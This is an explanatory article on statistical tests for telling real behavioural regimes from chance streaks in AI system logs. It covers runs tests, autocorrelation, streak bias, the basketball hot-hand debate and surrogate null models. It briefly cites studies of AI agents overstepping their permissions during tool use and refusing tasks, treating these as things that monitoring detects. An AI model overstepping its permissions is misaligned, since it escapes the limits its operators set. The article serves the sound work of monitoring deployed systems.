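# Telling real behavioural regimes from chance in AI system logs: null models for persistence

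## What it means to say that an AI system has behavioural regimes

A behavioural regime is a stretch of an AI system's log in which the system's behaviour follows a different distribution from that in the surrounding stretches. If a chatbot refuses about one request in fifty for most of a month but one in five during the third week, the third week is a separate regime, provided the difference is not due to chance. Some authors call a regime a "phase" or "state".

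That proviso is hard to check, because outputs that have no influence on one another still come in streaks, and people who scroll through a log notice them. Telling chance streaks from real regimes is a statistical problem, and most of the tools for it are older than language models.

### What a log holds, and why people search it for regimes

A log is a time-ordered record of a system's outputs, grouped into sessions. A session is one conversation, one task run, or one trajectory of an agent, which is a system that works in a loop and calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that logs may also contain prompts, reasoning traces, tool results, timestamps, token counts and error codes. Most of these are context for the study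 of regimes, which needs a score or label for each output, in order. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) represents each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that followed, and applies a scoring function that turns the interaction and its history into one number. Statisticians test the resulting series S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.

The scores can come from a rule, from human raters, or from a second language model acting as judge. Rules are easy to run but brittle. When Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals among agents attempting computer-security challenges, they first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the transcripts by hand revealed clear refusals in other words, and the wording varied most between model generations. A keyword count could therefore jump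 when the model is updated, even if the refusal rate had not changed.

Model judges handle varied wording better, but their labels can be poor too. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave three model judges 600 trajectories in which agents overstepped their permissions during multi-step tool use. The judges' agreement on the reasons for failure was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.085 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper therefore treats those labels as exploratory. A streak in labels of that quality may come from the judge rather than the agent. Recording more detail does not fix this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence for the claims that analysts base on them.

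One practical reason to search logs for regimes is the suspicion that a service has got worse, as in the spring 2026 dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Xie writes that a deployed system's users, mix of prompts, retrieval sources, model and refusal policy can all change, and that the operator's question is whether the system has entered a new regime.

Another example is drift over long tasks. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift set in after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. There are also episodes of misbehaviour, where the worry is that an agent that has ignored a permission once will keep ignoring permissions for a while.

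### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a monitor has flagged 100 of the 1,000 outputs in a log. Someone who says that "the system has a problem with careless tool use" may mean that the flag rate is high, that the flags cluster in time, or that the system moves between distinct careful and careless states. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

Showing that a model has a high rate of some behaviour takes only a count and a fair comparison. The comparison is harder, because the tasks, rather than the model, may be causing the flags. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) addressed this problem using 345,667 real trajectories, and found that behavioural differences between models remained stable after controls for the task and the harness (the software that wraps a model and gives it tools). This supports claims of the form "this model does X more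 than that one", but a model can differ from others in this way every day without having regimes.

How a data set was selected also affects the rates measured on it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* included only test scenarios in which at least two of eight trial runs showed drift, so a high drift rate on those scenarios is partly a result of the selection.

The number of flags in a log doesn't show whether they cluster. A hundred flags scattered through the log and a hundred flags packed into five bunches of twenty give the same 10% rate. The second log shows persistence, the tendency of an output to resemble the outputs just before it more than chance would make it. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, a statistical study of streaks in basketball shooting, call a process streaky if the probability of a success after several successes in a row is higher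 than the overall probability, or higher than the probability after several failures in a row. Replacing "success" with "flag" is enough to apply this definition to a log. They also separate the question of whether any dependence exists from the question of how widespread and how large it is. A positive result from a test that covers many shooters at once means that at least one of them departs from chance, but it does not identify which. The same is true of a test that covers many sessions.

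Saying that a system has distinct states is a stronger claim still. If the system alternates between a careful state with 2% flags and a careless one with 40%, and each state lasts, flags will cluster in the log, but they can also cluster for other reasons. Hard tasks may have arrived together. One error left in the agent's context may make the next error likelier, without any lasting state. Or behaviour may change gradually, with no boundary between states. In *Agent Drift*, for example, the simulated agents' score on the paper's drift index fell gradually, by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points later. "Detectable drift" starts at a particular interaction only because the paper counts any score below 0.85 as drift. To establish states, an analyst has to show that a model with separate levels and switches between them explains the log better than gradual change, a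 mix of tasks, or errors that lead to more errors.

### The vocabulary of testing, on a log of ten outputs

Suppose a short log has ten outputs, with 1 for a flagged output and 0 for an unflagged one:

0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0

The three flags are consecutive, and we want to test whether they form a bad patch. A test starts with a null hypothesis, which is the uninteresting explanation, stated precisely enough to work out what data it would produce. Here the null is that every output had the same probability of being flagged, regardless of what came before it. The test also needs a test statistic, a single number computed from the log. We can use the length of the longest run of flags, where a run is an unbroken stretch of identical labels. In this log, that length is 3.

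Under the null, and given that there are three flags, all 120 ways of placing them among the ten positions are equally likely. In 8 of these, the three flags are adjacent. The p-value is the probability, under the null, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is 8/120, or about 0.067. This is above the customary 0.05 threshold even though the flags are packed as tightly as possible, so ten outputs are too few for this test to reach the threshold with three flags. The p-value means that, if the null is true, about one log in fifteen with three flags in ten outputs will have all three adjacent. It does not mean that the null has a 6.7% chance of being true.

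The calculation assumes that the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. This makes the 120 placements equally likely. Outputs are independent if knowing some of them does not change the probabilities for the rest. Independent outputs with the same flag probability are always exchangeable, but exchangeable outputs need not be independent. Suppose a coin toss before the log begins decides whether a sloppy or a careful model version produces the whole log. An early flag then makes later flags more likely, because it is evidence of the sloppy version, so the outputs are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because no position in the log differs from any other. Independent outputs are not exchangeable if their flag probabilities differ. For example, if five hard tasks precede five easy ones, the outputs may be independent,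 but flags are more likely in the first half.

Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the context, and updates change the model. If ordinary use already breaks exchangeability, rejecting it in a test shows only that order matters in some way, which almost everyone would have accepted beforehand.

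### How many streaks chance produces

People judge streaks poorly by intuition, so it helps to calculate how many to expect by chance. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) gives the argument for coin tosses, and it also applies to 1,000 independent outputs that each have a 10% chance of being flagged. A run of flags can begin only at the start of the log or just after an unflagged output, and there are about 900 unflagged outputs. About a tenth of these are followed by a flag, which gives about 90 runs. On average, about 9 of those runs have length two or more, and about 0.9 have length three or more. In general, n outputs with flag probability p contain about n(1−p)pᵏ runs of length k or more.

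Some logs have two or three long runs, so an average of 0.9 per log means that fewer than 90% of logs have at least one. In a long sequence, the number of such runs very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events (Novak, 2019, *Poisson approximation*). The probability that a log has no long run is then exp(−n(1−p)pᵏ), and the probability that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−n(1−p)pᵏ).

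| Length of streak | Share of logs with such a streak, 10% flagged | Share of logs with such a streak, 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 59% | over 99% |
| 4 or more | 9% | 72% |
| 5 or more | 1% | 23% |
| 6 or more | 0.1% | 5% |

Three flags in a row occur by chance in more than half of all logs of this kind, even though they look like an incident on a dashboard. Five in a row is rare. The right-hand column shows that doubling the flag rate makes streaks of five common even when the outputs are independent, so a high rate can be mistaken for clustering.

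Reading many logs has a similar effect. Among 100 independent logs at the 10% rate, the chance that at least one contains a streak of five is again about 59%. Schilling gives the example of a roulette table in Monte Carlo where black came up 26 times in a row in 1913. The odds against this happening in any particular 26 spins are about 68 million to one. But Schilling estimates that half a billion spins of honest roulette have ever been played, and his formula predicts a longest run of 27 among them.

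In a random sequence of two equally likely symbols, the symbol changes from one position to the next about half the time. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, reviewed experiments in which people produced or judged such sequences, and found that the sequences people regard as most random change about 60% of the time. The runs in truly random sequences seem too long to them.

Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception*, doubt that "bias" is the right word. They point out that in 20 random binary digits the pattern 0000 is missing about 53% of the time and 0001 only about 25% of the time, although both appear equally often on average. This is because occurrences of 0000 can overlap, so they cluster in fewer sequences. People who only ever see short stretches are therefore right to find a run of four unusual. When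 the researchers asked twelve students to imitate a random source, the students came close to it by this measure. This defence is fair, but someone who reads a log of 1,000 outputs with expectations formed on short stretches will repeatedly flag runs that chance alone would produce.

### The order of the work

The analyst first measures persistence, using a statistic fixed before anyone has picked out the interesting stretch. The next step is to choose a null model that includes the ordinary sources of clustering known to be in the log, such as task changes or session boundaries, and test against it. If the test rejects the null, the analyst checks the categories, because a threshold, a set of bins or a clustering algorithm can turn a smooth series into blocks that look like states. The analyst looks for a cause last. Falk and Konold describe how people who see patterns in random events invent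 unnecessary explanations. This is easy to do with deployed AI systems, because model updates, prompt edits and new users arrive so often that some change will fall close to almost any streak.

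## Measuring persistence and its chance level

The simplest measure of persistence is the stay fraction, the share of adjacent pairs of outputs that carry the same label. In the ten-output log used above, 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0, seven of the nine adjacent pairs match, so the stay fraction is 7/9, or about 0.78. Like every persistence statistic, it means little without the value expected from independent outputs. These values are often surprising, and a thirty-year consensus about streaks in basketball rested partly on a wrong chance value.

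### Counting switches

If outputs are independent and label j has frequency pⱼ, two consecutive outputs both have label j with probability pⱼ². The expected stay fraction is therefore the sum of the squared frequencies, p₁² + p₂² + … With two labels at 90% and 10%, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a log in which an agent "stays in the same state" 82% of the time may have no persistence at all. With labels at 97% and 3%, the chance value is 0.94.

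The analyst usually has to estimate the label frequencies from the log itself. If nⱼ of the n outputs carry label j and one of them comes first in a pair, only nⱼ − 1 of the remaining n − 1 outputs can match it. The expected stay fraction is then the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over all labels, divided by n(n − 1). For the ten-output log this gives 0.53, whereas summing the squared frequencies gives 0.58. The two results hardly differ in a log of 1,000 outputs.

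Rescaling the stay fraction as (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) helps compare logs with different flag rates. The rescaled value is 0 at the chance level and 1 if the label never changes. A stay fraction of 0.91 in a log with 10% flags becomes 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In a log with 3% flags, the same 0.91 is below the chance level.

Counting runs gives the same information in another form. Every switch starts a new run, so the number of runs is one more than the number of switches. The Wald–Wolfowitz runs test, which carries the names of two statisticians, compares this number with its distribution under independence. With n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged outputs, the mean and variance are

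mean = μ = 1 + 2n₁n₀/n

variance = (μ − 1)(μ − 2)/(n − 1)

Persistence produces fewer runs than a random order would, and a tendency to alternate produces more. If 100 flags are randomly ordered among 1,000 outputs, the number of runs has a mean of 181 and a standard deviation of 5.7, so a log with 150 runs is far below the chance range.

Analysts often treat the number of runs as normally distributed, which is unsafe in short logs. The ten-output log has 3 runs, while random ordering gives a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The normal approximation puts the probability of 3 runs or fewer at about 0.04. Direct counting shows that 10 of the 120 possible arrangements have 3 runs or fewer, a probability of 0.08.

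### Run lengths

If outputs are independent, a run of a label with frequency p ends at each new output with probability 1 − p, so its mean length is 1/(1 − p). If 10% of outputs are flagged, flagged runs average 1.1 outputs and unflagged runs average 10, but about one unflagged run in twenty reaches 30 outputs or more by chance.

With two labels, mean run length adds almost nothing to the count of runs, because runs of flags and non-flags alternate. It becomes useful with three or more labels. If an agent's outputs are labelled "normal", "refusal" or "tool error", the mean run length of each label can show that tool errors persist and refusals do not, whereas a single stay fraction combines them.

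To find the typical longest run, we set the previous section's formula for the number of long runs, n(1 − p)pᵏ, equal to one and solve for k, which gives ln(n(1 − p))/ln(1/p). The table lists the values to expect from 1,000 independent outputs.

| Statistic | 10% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stay fraction | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Number of runs (95% range) | 170 to 192 | 470 to 532 |
| Mean run of flags | 1.1 | 2 |
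| Mean run of unflagged outputs | 10 | 2 |
| Typical longest run of flags | 3 | 9 |
| Typical longest run of unflagged outputs | 44 | 9 |

The longest run is good at detecting one short, intense burst, such as when a broken tool makes every call fail until someone repairs it. It is poor at detecting a patch in which the behaviour is only more common than usual, because a single clean output ends the run. A patch of 50 outputs with a 40% flag rate would contain about 20 flags instead of 5, yet it would produce a run of four or more flags only about half the time. Switch counts add up small amounts of persistence across the whole log, but they can miss a short burst, because a single burst of eight flags removes only a handful of runs from the 181 expected.

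### Looking further back than one output

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself a fixed number of steps earlier. For scores x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄, the usual estimate at lag k is

rₖ = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs over the n − k pairs that are k steps apart and the lower sum runs over all n outputs. It needs no categories, so the analyst can apply it to raw scores. Under independence it is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 outputs. For two labels, r₁ is nearly the same number as the rescaled stay fraction. What autocorrelation adds is the longer lags.

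Autocorrelations at longer lags matter when the system has lasting states. In the earlier example, 2% of outputs are flagged in the careful state and 40% in the careless state. If the careless state lasts 20 outputs on average and covers enough of the log to make the overall rate 10%, the flags have an autocorrelation of 0.25 at lag 1 and 0.14 at lag 10. If there were no lasting states and each flag only made the next one more likely, an autocorrelation of 0.25 at lag 1 would fall to 0.06 at lag 2 and almost zero by lag 5. Slow decay therefore points to something that lasts, although a batch of hard tasks or a gradual drift would also cause it.

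A binary label also loses much of the state's persistence. In the example, the state has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.94, but only 0.25 of this is left in the flags, because most outputs in the careless state are still clean. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, make this point about basketball. Suppose a shooter hits about half of his shots and is "hot" a tenth of the time, with a hit rate 20 percentage points higher. His hits have a lag-1 autocorrelation of at most 0.014, which is too small to detect in 100 shots, where the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. One hit raises the probability that he is hot only from 10% to 14%. Three hits in a row raise it to about 24%, if the hot state lasts that long.

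For this reason, a further statistic measures the rate of a behaviour just after a streak of it. It is the share of flagged outputs among those that directly follow k flags in a row. Researchers often subtract the share of flagged outputs among those that follow k unflagged outputs in a row. If outputs are independent, the true value of this difference is zero. With k = 1, the difference is close to r₁. Miller and Sanjurjo therefore regard the runs test, the lag-1 correlation and the k = 1 difference as roughly the same test, and a weak one when the regime is a hidden state.

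But a larger k isn't always better. For sequences with a 50% success rate, Ritzwoller and Romano calculated that the k = 1 difference has twice the signal, relative to its noise, of the k = 3 difference when the probability of a success changes after a single success or failure. The ratio is reversed when the probability changes only after three successes or failures in a row. The analyst therefore has to choose k before looking at the log, based on what they expect a regime to look like.

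For rare behaviours, persistence has to be measured after a single flag rather than after a streak, because too few outputs follow a streak. In 1,000 independent outputs with a 10% flag rate, about 100 outputs follow a flag, but only about one follows three flags in a row.

### A fair coin that seems to avoid streaks

Miller and Sanjurjo proved that in a finite sequence of fair coin flips, the expected proportion of heads among the flips that follow a head is always less than one half, even though the true probability of heads after a head is one half.

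Their smallest case is three flips. The researcher writes down each flip that comes directly after a head and computes the proportion of heads among these flips. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, give nothing to write down. The other six are equally likely:

| Sequence | Flips directly after a head | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THT | T | 0 |
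| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The proportions add up to 2½, so their average over the six sequences is 5/12, or about 0.42. The coin is fair, and four of the eight flips written down are heads. The average falls below one half because every sequence has equal weight, so the two heads in HHH count for no more than the single tail in HTT.

Two mechanisms affect the expected proportion in longer sequences. The first is that a head that starts a pair cannot also be the flip that follows it. If a sequence of n flips contains n₁ heads, this leaves n₁ − 1 heads among the other n − 1 flips, so the expected proportion of heads after a head is (n₁ − 1)/(n − 1) instead of n₁/n. The expected stay fraction of the ten-output log was lower for the same reason.

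For streaks of k heads, where k is at least two, overlap between streaks adds to the shortfall. If a head follows a streak, the next flip also follows a streak and is counted, whereas a tail rules out the next k flips. The tail therefore shares its sequence with fewer counted flips than a head would, so it gets more weight in that sequence's proportion.

The bias is much larger for longer streaks. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is only 0.35, according to Miller and Sanjurjo. The difference between the proportion of heads after a streak of heads and the proportion after a streak of tails is even more biased, because the first is too low and the second too high. In Ritzwoller and Romano's simulations of 100 fair flips, this difference averaged −1 percentage point for streaks of one, −3 for two, −8 for three and −18 for four.

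### Short sessions

The bias shrinks as a sequence gets longer, because one missing flag matters less among many. AI logs often consist of short sessions, and an analyst may quite reasonably compute the rate after a flag within each session and then average over sessions. For streaks of one, Miller and Sanjurjo have an exact formula for the expected result. With independent outputs it gives these values:

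| Outputs per session | Expected rate after a flag, true rate 10% | Expected rate after a flag, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 8.2% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 49.9% |

Collecting more sessions doesn't remove this bias. Ten thousand sessions of 20 outputs give an average very close to 6.8%, with a tiny margin of error, and an analyst who compares this with 10% will wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more careful after a mistake.

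The obvious remedy is to pool the outputs that follow a flag across all sessions and compute the share of them that are flagged. If every session has the same flag rate, the bias disappears as the number of sessions grows. If the rates differ, pooling errs in the other direction, as Miller and Sanjurjo point out for shooters of different ability. Suppose half the sessions have a flag rate of 2% and the other half 18%, with independent outputs within each session. The overall rate is 10%, but the pooled rate after a flag is 16.4%, because most flags come from the sessions with the 18% rate.

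An analyst who can generate more outputs, as in an evaluation, can avoid the bias. Miller and Sanjurjo note that the proportion is unbiased if the researcher keeps going until a fixed number of trials have followed a streak. With an existing log, the analyst can use a permutation test, which compares the statistic with its value in shuffled copies of the same sessions, because those copies have the same bias.

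Autocorrelation from short series is biased downward for a similar reason. The deviations from a session's own mean add up to zero, so if one output is above the mean, the others are on average below it. The product of two different deviations is therefore negative on average, even when the outputs are independent. Averaged over all orderings of the scores in a session of n outputs, the lag-1 autocorrelation r₁ is exactly −1/n. This is negligible for 1,000 outputs, but −0.05 for 20 and −0.1 for 10. A real autocorrelation of about 0.05 in sessions of 20 would be estimated as near zero.

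Miller and Sanjurjo connect their result for streaks of one to the Hurwicz bias, long known to economists, which is the tendency of regressions to underestimate how strongly a short time series depends on its own past. The bias is worse when the data consist of many short series, as in a log cut into sessions, and the model gives each series its own mean. Subtracting one mean for the whole log avoids most of the bias, but then differences between good and bad sessions appear as autocorrelation.

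### The hot hand

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) tested the belief that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Fans held this belief. They asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half his shots, and on average the fans expected him to make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss.

The main test was a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. It removed the influence of defenders and shot selection. Almost all the players took 100 shots, from a distance at which the experimenters expected them to make about half. They hit 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not significant in a standard test (p = 0.49), and the researchers called the belief in the hot hand a cognitive illusion. Textbooks and popular books repeated this conclusion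 for three decades.

The test assumed that a player without a hot hand would show a difference of zero. For 100 shots at a 50% hit rate, however, Miller and Sanjurjo calculated an expected difference of −8 percentage points, so the observed difference of +4 was 12 points above chance. When they corrected each player's result using that player's hit rate and number of shots, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Of the 25 players for whom they could compute the difference, 19 now had one in the direction of streakiness, and for 5 of them it was significant. Permutation tests, which need no separate correction, gave consistent results.

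In a later replication with 40 shots per player, players did 2 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The difference expected by chance in sequences this short is −20 points, so the corrected result is +18. Without the correction, the result would look like evidence against the hot hand.

Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion. They consider their estimates conservative because three hits are only a rough sign that a player is in a hot state. Ritzwoller and Romano accept their mathematics and reproduce the bias, but disagree with them about how much the corrected data can show.

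If 26 players all shoot at random and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 74%. Ritzwoller and Romano ran permutation tests on every player and applied a correction that keeps this chance at 5% for the whole group, so the smallest p-value must be below about 0.002 to count as significant. They used eight versions of the test, combining streaks of one to four with two ways of measuring the excess. The tests consistently rejected randomness for only one player, labelled Shooter 109 in the data set. One version also rejected it for a second player, and the versions with streaks of four did not reject it for any player.

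Shooter 109 missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. His p-value for streaks of one is 0.0001. With 26 players, chance would produce a p-value this small in only about one in 400 experiments.

Ritzwoller and Romano also tested all 26 players together. When they compared the hit rate after three straight hits with the rate after three straight misses, the p-value was 0.004. With streaks of one, it was 0.15. After they removed Shooter 109, only the test that had given 0.004, out of eight group tests, still had a p-value below 0.05. That result still supports the wider claim, but it depends on one choice of statistic. The five significant players in the earlier reanalysis don't contradict this, because five out of 25 is evidence about the group, not about any one player.

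The other issue is whether the experiments were large enough. That depends on how big a realistic hot hand would be, which is where the two sides differ most. Ritzwoller and Romano assumed that streaks change a player's hit rate by less than hit rates differ between professional players. In what they consider a generous case, half of all players gain 3.8 percentage points after a streak of hits and lose 3.8 after a streak of misses. Averaged over all players, the hit rate is then 3.8 points higher after hits than after misses, less than a third of the 13 points that Miller and Sanjurjo estimated. Readers who find 13 points plausible will think the 1985 experiment informative, while others will suspect that a few extreme players and a small sample inflated the estimate.

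None of the four controlled experiments that Ritzwoller and Romano examined had adequate power to detect the effect in their generous case if it sets in after three shots. By their approximation, the Cornell experiment would have detected it about a quarter of the time. They conclude that the data cannot support strong claims in either direction about how streaky basketball players are. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots in all, about as many observations as 25 AI evaluation sessions with 100 scored outputs each.

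## Choosing the null hypothesis

A constant hit rate was a sensible null hypothesis for the Cornell players, who shot under controlled conditions. The null for an AI log has to allow for ordinary sources of clustering, such as batches of hard tasks or requests that differ between day and night. If it leaves one out, a small p-value may reflect only that source.

The table lists four nulls, starting with the one that is usually easiest to reject. To test each one, the analyst compares the log with surrogate series, which are generated to obey the null and keep chosen properties of the real log.

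| Null hypothesis | What the surrogates keep | What a rejection is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs with one rate | The labels or scores, in any order | Differences between sessions, a trend, memory or states |
| Independent outputs with a rate for each session or task type | The labels or scores of each session or task type | Memory or a change of rate within those groups |
| Independent outputs with a rate that follows the time of day or a slow trend | The rate at each hour or date | Memory, or changes of rate that the cycle or trend does not cover |
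| Short memory without distinct states | The overall rate and the resemblance between neighbouring outputs | Longer memory, or a rate that changes |

Each null excludes everything listed beside it in the right-hand column. Rejecting a null shows that at least one of those things is present, but not which one. Later nulls in the list do not always allow for everything that earlier ones do. For example, short memory with a single rate does not allow for differences between sessions. Analysts can combine nulls, for instance by giving each session its own rate and allowing short memory.

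### A log whose sessions differ

An example log has 20 sessions with 20 outputs each. Ten sessions have 7 flagged outputs each and the other ten have 1 each, so 80 of the 400 outputs are flagged. Within the sessions there are 380 pairs of adjacent outputs, and in 108 of them exactly one output is flagged.

To test the null hypothesis that outputs are independent and share one flag rate, the analyst shuffles all 400 labels. The two outputs in any pair then differ with probability 2 × 80 × 320/(400 × 399), or 0.321, so the expected number of switches in 380 pairs is 121.9, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The log has about 14 fewer, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.015 under the normal approximation. Based on this test alone, the analyst would report that flags persist.

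If each session has its own flag rate, the analyst shuffles labels only within sessions. A session with k flags among n outputs then has an expected 2k(n − k)/n switches, which is 9.1 for a session with 7 flags and 1.9 for a session with 1 flag. The expected total for the whole log is 110, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The observed 108 switches now have a p-value of about 0.38, so differences between sessions explain the apparent persistence.

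That difference is itself too large to be chance. If every output had the same 20% chance of being flagged, the number of flags per session would have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Here every session is 3 flags away from the mean, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 logs. So the analyst has found something real, and the place to look for its cause is whatever distinguishes the two groups of sessions, such as the task or the user. If the ten heavy sessions contain all the browser tasks, a null with one rate per task type would also explain the difference.

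The p-value of 0.38 doesn't show that outputs within a session are independent. The result would have been significant at the 5% level only if the log had 99 switches or fewer, 10% below the expected number. A test on a log of this size would usually miss persistence weaker than that.

A rejection would also have needed careful interpretation, because shuffling within sessions assumes that a flag is as likely at the end of a session as at the start. If an agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, the flags cluster towards the end, and the test can reject the null even if no mistake influenced another.

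### Rates that change with the clock

A flag rate that varies over the day or drifts over months also produces clustering. For a daily cycle, the analyst can shuffle outputs only with others from the same hour of the day. For a slow trend, shuffling within blocks so short that the rate barely changes is sufficient. The analyst can also fit a smooth curve to the flag rate and draw each surrogate label at random with the probability the curve gives for that moment.

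The clustering from such cycles is usually weak. If half the outputs come at night with a 5% flag rate and half by day with a 15% rate, the lag-1 autocorrelation is only about 0.03. This is no larger than the chance variation in a log of 1,000 outputs. In a log of 10,000, chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the same cycle will often be enough to reject independence. The null therefore has to include more of these ordinary influences as the log grows.

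Schreiber and Schmitz (2008), in *Surrogate time series*, a review of surrogate methods in physics, tested 1,500 daily returns on a German future against a null that allowed for slow change. The returns fluctuated widely in some periods and little in others. They repeatedly swapped pairs of returns to produce surrogates that contained exactly the same values and closely matched the original's autocorrelation up to five days and its mean and variance in sliding windows of 100 days. They then measured how different each series looked when run backwards. The original did not stand out from 19 surrogates on this measure, so they could not reject the null of short-range correlation with a slowly changing mean and variance.

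The surrogates reproduced changes on timescales longer than the chosen 100 days, so only faster structure could have led the test to reject the null hypothesis. Similarly, if the null model for an AI log lets the rate drift from month to month, an analyst can still detect a bad afternoon, but not a bad quarter.

### Short memory without states

In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of each label depends only on the label just before it. Suppose 10% of outputs are flagged and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.25. The matching chain produces a flag 32.5% of the time after a flagged output and 7.5% of the time after an unflagged one. To make a surrogate, the analyst estimates these two probabilities from the log and draws labels in sequence, restarting at each session boundary.

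The counterpart for scores is an autoregressive process, in which each score is a weighted sum of earlier scores plus fresh noise. The simplest version is

xₜ − μ = φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

where μ is the mean, φ sets the strength of the memory and εₜ is the noise. Its autocorrelation at lag k is φᵏ, so the memory fades quickly unless φ is close to 1.

These nulls include persistence, so they test whether one step of memory is enough to explain it. The analyst cannot test this with the number of switches, because the chain was fitted to reproduce that number. The number of flags in successive windows of 50 outputs is more useful. With a 10% flag rate, its mean is 5 for any process. Its standard deviation is 2.1 for independent outputs, 2.7 for the Markov chain above, and 5.4 for the careful and careless states of the previous section, which have the same lag-1 autocorrelation as the chain, 0.25.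 Lasting states produce some windows with hardly any flags and others with fifteen or more, a spread that one step of memory rarely produces.

A Markov chain fitted to the whole 400-output log would produce about 108 switches, as observed. But its flag counts per session would have a standard deviation of only about 2.0, compared with the observed 3, so we can reject the chain based on the session counts.

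Another way to make surrogates for labels requires no probability estimates. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (Lehnertz, 2024) describes a technique that shuffles the time intervals between detected events. Applied to flags, it keeps every gap length but puts the gaps in random order, so the number of flags directly after another flag stays the same. In a first-order chain the gaps are independent of one another, so their order is random. If short gaps occur next to other short gaps more often than in the surrogates, the flags have some structure that one step of memory cannot explain.

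A series can be consistent with a short-memory null even when the system behind it is complicated. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, give the example of daily temperatures, expressed as departures from the seasonal average. An autoregressive process with one step of memory is hard to reject for such data, yet physical models of the atmosphere predict temperature much better. Temperature alone reveals very little about the atmosphere that produces it. The same could easily be true of a log that reduces each of a model's outputs to one label.

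### Surrogate series from Fourier phases

Physicists developed surrogate methods in the search for chaos, the irregular behaviour that simple deterministic rules can generate. Their measures of chaos also gave values that suggested chaos for ordinary correlated noise. According to Schreiber and Schmitz, one very common null in this field goes back to *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler and colleagues, 1992). Under this null, a linear Gaussian process with constant coefficients produced the data. "Linear" means that each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and normally distributed noise, so the autoregressive process above is the simplest case. With constant coefficients, such a process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time.

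This null covers a family of processes with unknown weights. One could estimate the weights and simulate the fitted process, which Schreiber and Schmitz call making "typical realisations". They point out that the fit makes the data look more typical of the model than they are, which biases the test against rejection. They prefer "constrained realisations". These are surrogates generated without a fitted model and made to share certain measured properties with the data. Shuffling is the simplest example, since every shuffled copy contains exactly the original values.

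To constrain the autocorrelation as well, Theiler and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which writes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, its size, and a phase, its position in the cycle at the start of the series. The squared amplitudes determine the autocorrelations, and for a linear Gaussian process the mean and the autocovariances (the autocorrelations before rescaling by the variance) describe everything there is to know. The method therefore has three steps:

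1. Compute the amplitude |Sₖ| and the phase of each wave in the series.
2. Keep the amplitudes and replace the phases with random angles between 0 and 2π.
3. Add the waves up again.

The surrogate has the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the original and is otherwise random. Any regime that depended on many waves lining up at one moment is absent from it. The textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) notes that autocorrelation cannot serve as the test statistic here, because the method is designed to preserve it.

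Scores rarely follow a normal distribution. A model judge that marks outputs from 0 to 100 may score most of them above 90. To handle such cases, Theiler and colleagues widened the null to include a fixed distortion of the scale that preserves the order of the values. The analyst draws normally distributed numbers and arranges them so that the largest is where the largest score was, the second largest where the second largest score was, and so on. The analyst then randomises the phases of this series and rearranges the original scores to match the rank order of the result.

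When a series is short and strongly correlated, the rank adjustment in the amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform method weakens the surrogates' autocorrelation. The real data then look more persistent than the surrogates, and the test can reject a true null. Schreiber and Schmitz corrected most of this error by alternately restoring the Fourier amplitudes and the scores until neither changes much.

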